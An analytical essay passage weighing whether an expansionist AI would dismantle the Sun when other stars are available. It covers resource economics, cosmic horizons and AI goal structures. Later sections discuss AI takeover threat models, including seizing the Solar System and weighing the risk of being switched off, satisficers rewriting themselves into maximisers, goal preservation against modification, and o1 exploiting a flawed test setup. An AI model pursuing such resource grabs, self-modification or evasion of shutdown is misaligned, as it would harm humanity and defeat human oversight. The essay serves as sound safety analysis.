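In such a model, the scarcity rent falls to zero by the time the better grades run out. *Optimal Supply of a Depletable Resource with a Backstop Technology* calls this result Heal's theorem. Extracting the last unit costs as much as using the backstop, so there is no gain from saving it. Applied to stars, the theorem suggests that an AI with many slightly more distant stars available would have little reason to save the nearest ones.

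The theorem fits less well inside a single star. Mining usually gets more expensive with depth, so miners often leave some ore behind. But lifting the average kilogram from the Sun takes about a quarter less energy than lifting the first, because the Sun's own heat supplies part of the energy. If an AI found the first kilogram worth lifting, the energy required would probably not make it stop halfway.

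Unlike oil left in the ground, sunlight that nobody collects is lost, so Hotelling's reason for delay doesn't apply to it. It does apply to the Sun's mass, which hardly shrinks by itself. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) calculates that a star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass by shining over its whole life. An AI could therefore have good reason to build a Dyson swarm immediately but postpone star lifting.

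### The cost of distance

Other stars are expensive at first because of the wait. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, worked out how to account for it. The article is a joke, but he notes that the analysis makes sense. Suppose that a trip between two planets takes N years by the planets' clocks. A merchant who sends goods out and brings others back could have bought a bond instead and earned interest for 2N years. For the voyage to be worthwhile, it must return at least

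(1 + r)^(2N)

times what the merchant spent. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, but Krugman shows that this makes no difference, because the bond grows according to the clocks at home.

If an AI sent a probe to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light and had material sent back at the same speed, it would wait at least 17 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a unit of material would have to be worth 2.3 times as much on arrival as a unit available today. For a star 30 light-years away, the wait is 120 years and the factor is about 350, though a patient AI with a rate of 0.1 percent would need a factor of only 1.13. Probes can still be worth sending, because a probe uses almost no resources compared with the star it could harvest, but distant stars can't replace the Sun in the early years.

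The AI would also need time to build machinery at its destination. If that took 31 years, as it does at Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, supplies from the nearest star would take about half a century to arrive.

After those first decades, distant supply could spare the Sun if obtaining it came to require fewer resources than local extraction, as in the worked example. This would be difficult for material that the AI wanted to use at home. Accelerating a kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10^16 joules, which is 22 times the energy released by fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium. Even with perfect equipment and braking that used no energy, hydrogen fuel would have to travel at less than 12 percent of the speed of light to yield more energy than sending it took.

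Hydrogen from another star would have to travel much more slowly to take less energy than hydrogen from the Sun. The minimum energy for lifting a kilogram off the Sun would move a kilogram at about 620 kilometres per second, or 0.2 percent of the speed of light. At that speed, a shipment from Proxima Centauri would take about 2,000 years, even if extracting the hydrogen took no energy. If lifting gas from the Sun took a hundred times the minimum energy, as with lasers, the shipment could travel ten times faster and arrive in about 200 years. An AI would choose these shipments over the Sun only if it had very modest needs and was very patient.

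Some sources elsewhere are easier to use. Lifting gas from the surface of a red giant with the Sun's mass and 25 times its radius would take a twenty-fifth as much energy per kilogram as lifting it from the Sun. But the energy needed for lifting is so small compared with the energy the gas could supply that this saving alone would not justify the trip.

The table below applies the analysis to the four senses of "unlimited elsewhere". A patient agent values resources in the far future almost as much as resources today, while an impatient one discounts them by several percent a year. The table assumes that harvesting uses resources but has no other drawback. It also assumes, except in the last row, that the agent always has a use for more resources.

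| Supply elsewhere | Patient agent | Impatient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Endless but beyond reach | Uses the local stars, but may ration their mass because its real supply is finite | Uses the local stars early |
| Endless and reachable at finite speed | Uses local and distant stars, with less reason to ration the local ones | Uses the local stars early and gives little weight to distant ones |
| Endless and available at once | Gains nothing from the local stars | Gains nothing from the local stars |
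| Finite but more than the agent can use | Takes what it needs from the cheapest source, probably the Sun | Takes what it needs from the nearest source, the Sun |

In the last row, the Sun is safe only if the AI needs much less than the Sun can provide. An AI that needed the mass of a hundred stars would have more than enough in the galaxy, but it would probably still start with the Sun.

### Where the market model fits badly

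A single AI has no buyers, sellers or market prices, but economists can derive much of the theory for a single planner. *Optimal Supply of a Depletable Resource with a Backstop Technology*, for instance, proves Heal's theorem with a planning model. In such a model, the scarcity rent is the value to the planner of having one more unit in reserve.

The interest rate is harder to translate. In a market, it is what the owner could earn on other investments. For an AI still building its first machines, the equivalent is how fast those machines multiply. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the area of the swarm grows from 1 to about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres in a few decades, roughly tripling every year. At that rate, energy that arrived 8.5 years late would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as energy available today. Once the swarm was complete, growth at home would slow down and the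 AI's own patience would matter much more, so no single interest rate describes both periods.

A single AI could also avoid some of the problems Nordhaus found in real markets. Risk and taxes push private discount rates above the rate that is best for society, so owners sell too early. Few investors plan several decades ahead, and few check whether everyone's plans add up to more than the total stock. An AI that controlled the whole Solar System could check its own plans against the total stock, and might therefore use the Sun's mass more slowly than a market would.

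But Nordhaus was writing about resources that somebody owns. In Taylor's uncoordinated case, where many AI systems compete for the Sun, no system could count on keeping what it saved, so Hotelling's reason for saving would disappear however patient the systems were.

Location also matters, because for some purposes matter around another star is a poor substitute for matter nearby. If an AI wanted one tightly connected computer, parts ten light-years away would be of little use, because sending a question and getting the answer would take 20 years. A huge supply of distant matter would not reduce the value of nearby matter to that AI.

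The demand curve may be the part of the model that fits an expansionist AI worst. In the worked example, people want only a limited amount each year at any given price, so a cheap enough backstop can replace the local stock completely. But an AI with a linear goal values the billionth star as much as the first, so an easier source elsewhere doesn't reduce what it would gain from the Sun. Such an AI would leave the Sun alone only if harvesting it did its goal more harm than good.

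## Are the resources elsewhere unlimited?

The resources an AI could reach are probably limited. In the standard model of cosmology, an AI that set out from the Solar System could reach only about 20 billion galaxies, even if the universe contained infinitely many. Recent measurements have raised some doubt about that limit, because they suggest that dark energy, which causes it, may be weakening. But even without the limit, new stars would come within reach too slowly for an AI whose needs kept growing by a few percent a year.

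### Why an endless universe can offer a finite supply

The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away from each other. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how this affects a civilisation that wants to travel. He uses the standard model (ΛCDM), in which dark energy makes the expansion accelerate. Dark energy is an unknown form of energy that fills space, and the model assumes that its density never changes. In the long run, the distance between any two galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together doubles every 12 billion years.

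A ray of light sent from Earth always moves at the same speed, but the gap ahead of it keeps widening. Cosmologists keep track of its progress on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t compared with today. In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, but this covers only c dt / a(t) on today's map. The farthest it can ever get is therefore

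D = c ∫ dt / a(t),

where the integral runs from now to the end of time. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* gives the exact condition: an event horizon exists if and only if this integral is finite.

Suppose that distances doubled every 12 billion years, starting today. Measured in today's distances, light would cover 8.7 billion light-years in the first 12 billion years, then half as far in each later 12-billion-year period as in the one before. It would never cover more than 17.3 billion light-years, however long it travelled. Ord's figure for the real universe is slightly lower, at 16.5 billion, because space is still expanding somewhat faster than it will in the long run.

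Everything within that distance is in the reachable universe, which Ord calls the "affectable universe". Astronomers can see much farther, because the light now arriving left its source when space was smaller. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the event horizon, so nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today. Ord calculates that humans could never affect even 5 percent of the galaxies now visible.

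The event horizon lies beyond the Hubble sphere, though people often confuse the two. The Hubble sphere marks the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, about 14.4 billion light-years. A galaxy slightly beyond it is still within reach, because the expansion also carries a traveller away from home, and a fast enough traveller can eventually catch up.

The whole universe could be infinite, or finite but far larger than any of these regions. The difference has no practical effect for an AI that starts here.

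### How many galaxies are in reach?

Ord starts from an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space a million light-years on a side. That gives 17.5 billion galaxies in the reachable universe, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is uncertain. They contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

Other counts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how the probes travel. Armstrong and Sandberg put only 4.1 billion galaxies in range of their fastest probes. Ord's limit applies to something that always travels at the speed of light, whereas a probe launched at 99 percent of that speed and left to coast gradually slows down and reaches only about 14 billion light-years. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume fewer galaxies. Their figure of 116 million within about 4 billion light-years works out at 0.0004 per cube, less than half of Ord's density. Adjusting Ord's count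 for these two differences lowers it to about 5 billion, and Armstrong and Sandberg's use of older measurements of the universe's expansion probably explains most of the remaining gap.

| What the count includes | Distance limit (light-years) | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Everything visible from Earth now | 46.4 billion | 400 billion |
| Galaxies reachable at the speed of light | 16.5 billion | About 20 billion |
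| Galaxies in range of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest coasting probes | About 13 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Galaxies reachable at the speed of light, with time to return | 8.2 billion | About 2 billion |
| Galaxies reachable at a constant 10 percent of the speed of light | 1.65 billion | About 20 million |
| Galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way | A few million | 55, including the Milky Way |

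A machine that goes more than halfway to the horizon can never get back, and neither can its signals. This limits an AI that wants to bring anything home, even information.

The number of galaxies a traveller can reach depends heavily on its speed, because volume grows as the cube of distance. At a tenth of the speed, it can go a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as many galaxies. To hold a constant speed, it would have to keep its engines running or break the journey into shorter trips and relaunch each time.

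The reachable universe is shrinking. Its radius, measured in today's distances, falls by about one light-year each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. Each year's loss is about one part in 5 billion of the total, so a delay of a million years would lose only 0.02 percent, 100 million years about 2 percent, and a billion years about 20 percent. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. They affect how much an AI would lose by leaving the Sun alone for a while. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach.

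Much of the matter within reach may also be useless. Ord estimates that 98 percent of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies.

### Collecting energy without a horizon

Even without the event horizon, an AI would have to collect the energy. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) argues that a civilisation could gather only a finite amount in any universe that expands forever, because expansion thins out the supply faster than machines can collect it.

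The simplest case is a universe without dark energy, where matter controls the expansion and its density falls as 1/t². Suppose that each kilogram of machinery searches a fixed volume of space per year and turns everything it finds into more machinery. The total mass of machinery, m, then grows according to

dm/dt = k m / t²,

where k is a constant. The solution is

m = m₀ · exp[k (1/t₀ − 1/t)],

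where m₀ is the mass at the starting time t₀. As t increases, m approaches a ceiling of m₀ · exp(k/t₀) and never passes it. To escape the ceiling, each kilogram would have to search a volume per year that grew at least in proportion to t. Krauss and Starkman's general formula, which covers other kinds of energy and other rates of expansion, never asks for less than this.

They then argue that no machine could keep up. A machine that collects matter with short-range forces has a fixed reach. Gravity has no fixed range, but each object can pull in matter only from a limited region, because the expansion of the universe overcomes the object's gravity beyond it. The exception is a universe in which matter alone controls the expansion and ever larger clumps keep forming. There, the largest clumps eventually collapse into black holes, and anyone living in them would be caught in the collapse.

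Krauss and Starkman generously assume that a radiation collector's area grows as the square of its mass, as a black hole's does. Even then, it would collect only a finite amount of energy unless it started with roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. They also consider cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy that could stretch across the universe. A civilisation could mine a string by creating pairs of black holes along it, but such pairs would also form naturally and eventually consume the string.

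Several of their assumptions favour the civilisation. For example, they ignore the energy needed to run the machines and let the civilisation put all the energy it collects into building more. But they leave out exotic possibilities, such as using wormholes to make "baby universes", and assume that machines must bring matter in from outside. An AI that didn't need a central store could instead settle each new galaxy and use the matter there. Their argument doesn't clearly rule this out, and Ord finds that without an event horizon there would be no limit on the number of galaxies within reach.

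Ord is still cautious about calling such a supply unlimited. Many physicists suspect that most matter will eventually decay. If so, late arrivals would find only occasional particles and weak light, so thinly spread that collecting them might use more energy than it yields. Other civilisations might also have taken the space first.

A finite supply would matter less if an AI could do an unlimited amount with it. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life in an ever-cooling universe could hibernate for longer and longer periods, and so have infinitely many thoughts with finite energy. Krauss and Starkman reply that this fails if dark energy stays constant, because the cosmic horizon gives off faint radiation that sets a minimum temperature. They also argue that in other expanding universes, the alarm clocks that end each hibernation would eventually break.

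*The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes a possible way around the energy limit, which is to compute with logic gates that in theory use no energy. Krauss and Starkman considered this and replied that a finite machine has finite memory, so it must erase old information to make room for new thoughts, and erasing takes energy. But they estimated that the finite energy supply could support beings with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years.

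### Bringing stars home before they recede

Hooper's plan for pushing distant stars towards a central home, mentioned earlier, would enlarge the store that remains after the other galaxies have gone. The speed a star can reach depends on its brightness and mass:

v = √(2ηLΔt / M),

where L is the star's output, M its mass, Δt the time spent accelerating and η the share of the energy that goes into the star's motion. With η = 1, a star like the Sun reaches about 1.2 percent of the speed of light after a billion years.

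Reflecting the star's light in one direction would give the star less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would have to throw out part of the star, or part of another one, as propellant. Hooper doesn't work out the engineering. His speeds are upper limits, because the propellant would also carry energy away.

The best stars to collect have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars mostly burn out on the way, while lighter ones are too dim to escape the expansion. Hooper calculates the range for maximum travel speeds of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent of the speed of light. At 10 percent, the civilisation could collect suitable stars from about 160 million light-years away, or about 210 million at the extreme. At 1 percent, the range falls to about 65 million.

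Hooper's estimate of a several-thousandfold gain is for the fastest version and for the Local Group's starlight 30 billion years from now. Such a gain would matter a great deal to a civilisation that wants everything in one place. But a sphere with a radius of 210 million light-years contains only about two millionths of the volume of the reachable universe, so an AI that could use matter where it found it would have far more available.

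### Is dark energy weakening?

All the horizon figures depend on dark energy staying constant. The main evidence that it might not comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers can work out how fast space was expanding by measuring how large that distance appears at different times in the past.

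In March 2025, the DESI team published results from three years of observations, covering nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. According to *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report on Centrum.cz, DESI's data alone differ from the predictions for constant dark energy by 2.3 standard deviations (σ). Adding the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, raises the difference to 3.1σ. Also adding Type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, gives between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which set of supernovae the analysts use.

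If dark energy were constant, a 3σ difference would arise by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ, which would arise about once in 1.7 million tries, before they claim a discovery.

The strongest result, at 4.2σ, has since weakened. It relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, which other researchers have recalibrated. With the new calibration, *Study of dynamical dark energy* (2026) puts the evidence at only about 3σ. A review, *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), also warns that some choices of supernovae weaken the evidence considerably. Part of the signal could therefore come from an error in measuring the brightness of supernovae, not just from chance.

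Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, nevertheless says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

DESI has finished its main five-year survey of more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. The full analysis is expected in 2027, according to Centrum.cz, and observations will continue until about 2028, according to tportal's *Najveća 3D mapa svemira bi mogla slomiti modernu kozmologiju*. The results may not settle whether dark energy changes over time. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that even the extended DESI survey, combined with microwave background data, would reach only 3.9σ. Astronomers would still need better supernova data to reach 5σ.

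### What weaker dark energy would do to the horizon

The effect on the horizon depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. If w settled between −1 and −1/3, the expansion would still accelerate forever and there would still be a horizon, but it would be farther away. With Ord's values for everything else, a w of −0.9 from now on would put the horizon at about 19 billion light-years. A w of −0.7 would put it at about 30 billion, so the reachable universe would contain about six times as many galaxies as in the standard model.

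If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the expansion would stop accelerating and the horizon would disappear, so an AI could eventually reach any galaxy. In the terms used earlier, the universe would change from endless but beyond reach to endless and reachable at finite speed.

The DESI results suggest that w was below −1 in the distant past and is above −1 now. The usual formula for fitting the data is

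w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is again the scale of space and w₀ and wₐ are constants. With the pattern DESI found, wₐ is negative, so if the formula held in the future, w would keep rising as space grew and would eventually pass −1/3. But astronomers chose the formula because it is a simple way to describe the past, and nothing in the data shows that it will hold for billions of years to come.

Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion could reverse and end in a "Big Crunch". This would not give an AI unlimited galaxies, because the integral for D would stop at the crunch and still be finite, but it might give it unlimited energy. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes Frank Tipler's argument that a civilisation could fill a collapsing universe, steer its collapse and draw enough energy from it to live forever by its own clocks. Tipler also claimed that abundant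 resources would protect humanity from AI. But his scheme would require control over the whole universe, so it gives little reason to expect an AI to leave any star alone.

The supply could also be smaller than Ord's figures. If w fell below −1 and stayed there, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so an AI would have a limited time to use any resources at all.

### The light-speed limit on growth

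Now suppose that there is no horizon, that stars fill an infinite space evenly, and that nobody else wants them. This is the second sense of "unlimited" described earlier, in which the volume V within reach after t years is proportional to (vt)³, where v is the speed of the probes. The yearly growth rate of V is

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t.

The probes' speed cancels out of the growth rate, so even travelling at the speed of light can't improve it. After 10 years the supply is growing by 30 percent a year, after 150 years by 2 percent, and after 1,000 years by 0.3 percent. If an AI's needs grew by 2 percent a year, they would grow faster than its supply after year 150.

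The AI wouldn't run short immediately, since it could still have spare stars from earlier. Suppose it uses the Sun's whole output at the start, and there is one star as bright as the Sun for every 250 cubic light-years. Even if the AI expanded at the speed of light and used each star as soon as it got there, its needs would exceed its supply after about 800 years. The actual shortage would come sooner, because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc and stars become scarce above and below it.

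The size of the universe makes little difference if energy needs grow by 2 percent a year. Ord estimates the starlight of the reachable universe at 4 × 10^46 watts, or about 10^20 times the Sun's output. Needs that began at the Sun's output would reach that level in about 2,300 years. Light would cross only a small part of the Milky Way in that time.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a preprint from April 2026, applies the same reasoning to human energy use. Its authors work at MIT's business school and the rocket company Blue Origin. They assume that a civilisation starts at today's 633 exajoules a year, grows at a constant annual rate r, and expands to other stars only once it uses all the Sun's light. To sustain that growth, the radius of its territory must then grow at a rate of r/3 a year. Once the radius passed 3c/r, where c is the speed of light, the edge would have to move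 faster than light. The preprint calls this point the "Asimov limit", after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

| Yearly growth | Years until it uses all the Sun's light | Years until the light-speed limit | Radius at the limit (light-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,060 | 4,360 | 300 |
| 2% | 1,530 | 2,080 | 150 |
| 3% | 1,020 | 1,340 | 100 |
| 10% | 306 | 367 | 30 |
| 15% | 204 | 237 | 20 |

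The 15 percent rate is how fast AI's electricity use has grown over the last five years. At that rate, the civilisation would reach the limit with the light of only about 130 Suns. It would also have used up all the deuterium in Earth's oceans in under 150 years. Deuterium is a fuel for fusion, the kind of source Nordhaus treated as practically endless. The deuterium in the oceans holds over 20 million times as much energy as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium.

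Applying AI's growth rate to all human energy use overstates the starting point, since AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. But starting with a thousandth as much energy would delay each date in the last row by only 46 years.

The assumption of constant growth matters much more. The preprint fixes the growth rate in advance, regardless of scarcity, although it lists several things that could slow AI's growth, including higher energy prices, more efficient machines and a shortage of training data. Nothing has ever grown by 15 percent a year for two centuries on a scale close to this. The table therefore shows that such growth could not last, and it isn't a forecast of when anyone will need another star.

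An expansionist AI might at first grow much faster than the region it could reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm of collectors roughly triples in size every year. The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows that fast only for the first 2.7 years, before the sphere reaches even Proxima Centauri. While the AI grew at anything near that rate, almost all its energy and matter would have to come from the Solar System, however much lay beyond it.

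The shortage would ease if growth slowed. An AI that needed only a fixed number of new stars each year would soon have more than enough, because the number coming within reach each year rises as t². But as long as an AI's needs grow by a steady percentage, nearby matter will be scarce, even in an infinite universe with no horizon.

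## Do the AI's goals change the answer?

The answer can depend on the AI's goals. An AI that always has a use for more energy will keep taking stars, however many it has. If an AI's goal can only be achieved up to some limit, the AI may stop, or it may gain so little from another star that a minor reason to spare the Sun outweighs the gain. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would have a limited goal like this and, if it did, whether it would keep it.

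### How much is one more star worth?

A simple way to write a bounded goal is

U = 1 − e^(−R/K),

where R is the AI's resources and K sets the scale of its needs. The score is 0 with no resources, 0.63 when R equals K and 0.993 when R is 5K, and it never quite reaches 1. The value of a small extra amount falls in proportion to e^(−R/K). With 100K in hand, the AI would get only about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^-44, times as much from another unit as it got from the first.

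Even a tiny gain is better than none, so an AI that cares only about this goal will take the extra unit as readily as an AI with a linear goal would, provided the harvest passes the net-yield test. Multiplying all the first AI's scores by e^100 would change none of its choices, so the gain is small only compared with some other reason the AI has for acting.

The table below adds such a reason. It assumes that one star supplies K and that the AI loses one millionth of a point by taking a star, as in the earlier example of an AI that values stars by their logarithm.

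| Type of goal | Score with n stars | Value of one more star when it owns 1 | Value of one more star when it owns 100 | Stars it owns when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 1 | 1 | Never stops |
| Diminishing, no ceiling | ln n | 0.69 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Diminishing, with a ceiling | 1 − e^(−n) | 0.23 | 2 × 10^-44 | 14 |
| Fully satisfied by one star | n, up to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An AI in any of the last three rows eventually stops taking stars, but it would probably take the Sun first, and the first star is worth far more to it than a millionth of a point. Supply elsewhere would save the Sun only if the AI objected to using the Sun in particular, strongly enough to wait for other stars.

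A real machine might also round away very small gains. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds U to exactly 1 once R passes about 37K, though a designer could avoid this by storing 1 − U instead.

### Why a modest goal might lead to a large harvest

Even a goal that needs few resources could lead an AI to gather many. In one online discussion, a sceptic pointed out that an AI has reason to hoard energy only if a shortage holds it back. A machine that made gold ingots, for example, would run out of gold long before it ran out of sunlight. Someone replied that the machine could make more gold from lead or bismuth by nuclear reactions, or from pure energy. At perfect efficiency, the Sun's whole output would make about 4 million tonnes of matter a second, so energy would be the limit.

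The sceptic then argued that the most efficient way to get a sandwich is to buy one from a shop, and that no plan involving the Sun could be better. The reply, much like Bostrom's point about the 32 paperclips, was that an AI could never be completely certain of success. Someone might steal the sandwich, or it might go bad, and more resources would let the AI guard it and prepare a replacement.

We can put this in the same form as the bounded goal. Suppose that each extra K of resources removes the same share of the remaining risk. The chance that the AI gets its sandwich and keeps it is then

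1 − p₀ · e^(−R/K),

where p₀ is the chance of failure without any precautions. The AI wants only one sandwich, but it always has a slight reason to acquire more.

This assumes that taking more resources adds no risk of its own. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its sandwich. If trying to seize the Solar System carried a 1 percent chance that people would find out and switch the AI off, trying would make failure about 10,000 times as likely.

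A deadline would help too. The sceptic suggested asking for the sandwich quickly, which would leave the AI no time to harvest a star. The other side agreed that this was safer, but warned that an AI still running after a missed deadline might take over the universe to look for a way to travel back in time.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes training AIs to be averse to risk, so that a misaligned one might prefer a guaranteed modest payout to a gamble on taking over the world. With the bounded goal above, a guaranteed 5K scores 0.993, so the AI would gamble only if it thought a takeover had a better than 99.3 percent chance of success. An AI with a linear goal would give up five guaranteed stars for a one in 10^21 chance of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

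*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes the related proposal that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources. It argues that refusing needlessly makes a cooperative situation adversarial. The main candidate for this approach is an AI that wants high reward and doesn't mind having little influence.

Such deals would protect the Sun most in the early years, while people could still stop the AI. Once the AI controlled the Solar System, harvesting the Sun would be much less risky for it, and even a very small gain could be enough reason to do it.

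### Would a satisficer stay one?

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, while a maximiser looks for the best one. Even a satisficer that needed only a few gigawatts might not be safe. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that satisficing is not "reflectively stable", meaning that an AI might not remain a satisficer if it could rewrite itself or build other AIs. Building a maximiser is one way for a satisficer to reach its target. He compares this to a lazy person who could build hard-working genies, for whom building them might be the laziest thing to do.

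Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) had already set out the argument in more detail. A satisficer might score one point for each paperclip and be content with an expected score of 9. It could devise a complicated plan for making paperclips, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. A maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected score, so it should do at least as well as a satisficer, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer finds rewriting itself easier than planning, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to meet its target.

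One commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The satisficer, with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it refuses the 9. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its expected score is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below the target. If it became a maximiser before the toss, it would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

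Other commenters found gaps in the argument. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. If it can commit to a whole strategy in advance, it can plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. It might also avoid seizing power because that would provoke opposition. When several options are good enough, the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it picks. Armstrong's argument therefore shows only that a satisficer might build a maximiser.

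The exact form of the target also matters. Armstrong's satisficer considers only its expected score, so it would be content with a 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips, which gives an expected 10 paperclips. Another AI might give no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth in any outcome, so it would reject the gamble and make 9. Armstrong replies that this second AI is just a maximiser with a bounded goal, and he expects it to count its paperclips obsessively.

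*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes early research on a different kind of agent, which tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. Exceeding the target is as bad as falling short of it. Building a paperclip maximiser would no longer be an easy way to succeed, because the maximiser would overshoot. The agent might still seek spare resources to make sure it hits the target.

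### One open-ended goal among many

Yudkowsky also claims that an AI would have reason to enclose the Sun if even one of its goals were open-ended. Training might leave it with a hundred different goals that nobody chose. He thinks a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort, so at least one of the hundred would probably have no limit. The AI could always achieve that goal a little better by using a little more energy.

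Suppose that 99 of the wants follow the bounded formula and the last is linear, with a weight of one billionth:

U = 99 · (1 − e^(−R/K)) + 10^-9 · R/K.

At first, the 99 bounded wants account for almost everything the AI does. But once it has more than about 25.3K, the linear want becomes the main reason to keep expanding, because another unit of resources adds more through that want than through all the others combined.

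The linear want would not necessarily decide what happens to the Sun. Suppose the AI also had a want about the Sun, and would lose a thousandth of a point by harvesting it. The linear want could make up for that loss only if the Sun supplied a million times K. An open-ended want like this can therefore keep an AI expanding without making it take every star.

The claim assumes that the AI adds up its wants. If its overall score were instead the score of its least satisfied want, any bounded want would cap that score. The claim also assumes that training tends to produce unlimited goals, but a coding system could do its job just as well if it cared only about the quality of its code.

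Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly about persistence. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test equipment, started the program itself and got the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. That is plausible, but persistence at an assigned task doesn't show that the underlying goal has no limit.

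He also has a commercial argument that doesn't depend on how goals form. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies earn more from AIs that can solve harder problems, so they would keep building until they had more ambitious ones. The weak point is the assumption that solving hard problems requires ambitions beyond the problem itself.

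### Could an AI choose to be satisfied?

The economist Noah Smith expects self-modification to have the opposite effect. *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) explains why he isn't very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. In a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he argues that an AI able to rewrite its goals could give itself a "bliss point", a state in which it wants nothing more. Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, meaning that some slightly different bundle of goods would always suit a person better, but Smith thinks this assumption would fail for such an AI. He suggests letting fairly capable AIs change their own goals, so that one could become "a harmless stoner" instead of devouring the universe.

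Whether an AI would make itself content depends on how it judges the change. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would predict that a contented version of itself would make fewer, so it would refuse the change. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom similarly expects most agents to protect their present goals.

Smith's argument works better for an AI whose goal is its own satisfaction, such as one that wants a high reward and doesn't care where it comes from. Even that AI might want to prevent anyone from ever interrupting its satisfaction, which brings back the sandwich problem. It would have no such motive if the rewrite also removed any concern for the future.

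Smith also suggests developing space faster, so that AIs and humans compete less for the same resources. This could help if the AI needed more than Earth can spare but much less than the Solar System can provide. It would not help if more resources would always further the AI's goal.

### Goals about particular places

A goal can also be about a particular place, in which case a star elsewhere may not be a substitute for the Sun. *Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of human values. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, concern things near Earth and need few resources. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, grow with resources and apply equally to distant galaxies and the far future. Nardo imagines a settlement in which mundane values get the region around Earth and exotic values get nearly everything else, leaving both kinds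 about 99 percent satisfied.

Trade, bargaining or even war could produce this settlement, because each side would give up the most for the resources it cares about most. But Nardo puts the chance at only about 5 percent. Both kinds of values would need comparable influence when the resources were divided, and the division would then have to last. A misaligned AI that wanted endless paperclips would compete for distant stars and drive up their price. People with mundane values could also cause trouble by telling their AIs to make as much money as possible, which is an open-ended goal.

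An AI that cared only about distant galaxies would still need energy from the Sun at the start. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, it could power its fusion probes with six hours of sunlight and then leave the Sun to others. But its goal would give it no reason to do so. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent takes resources from regions because it doesn't care what happens there.

An AI that cares about nearby things won't always protect them either. An AI that wanted Earth to keep its natural sunlight would have a strong reason to spare the Sun, but one that wanted to turn the Solar System into a monument would take the Sun apart even if it already owned a billion galaxies. Nardo mentions Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges as places that believers would not exchange for copies elsewhere. If an AI felt that way about the Sun, having more stars elsewhere would not change the Sun's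 special value, but it would make it easier for the AI to do without the Sun's energy.

### When the universe already holds infinite value

An endless universe creates another problem for an AI with a linear goal. Bostrom's 2011 article *Infinite Ethics* describes this problem for moral theories that add up all the good in the world. If the universe already holds infinite good, adding a finite amount leaves the total unchanged, so by these theories it doesn't make the world better. Philosophers call this infinitarian paralysis.

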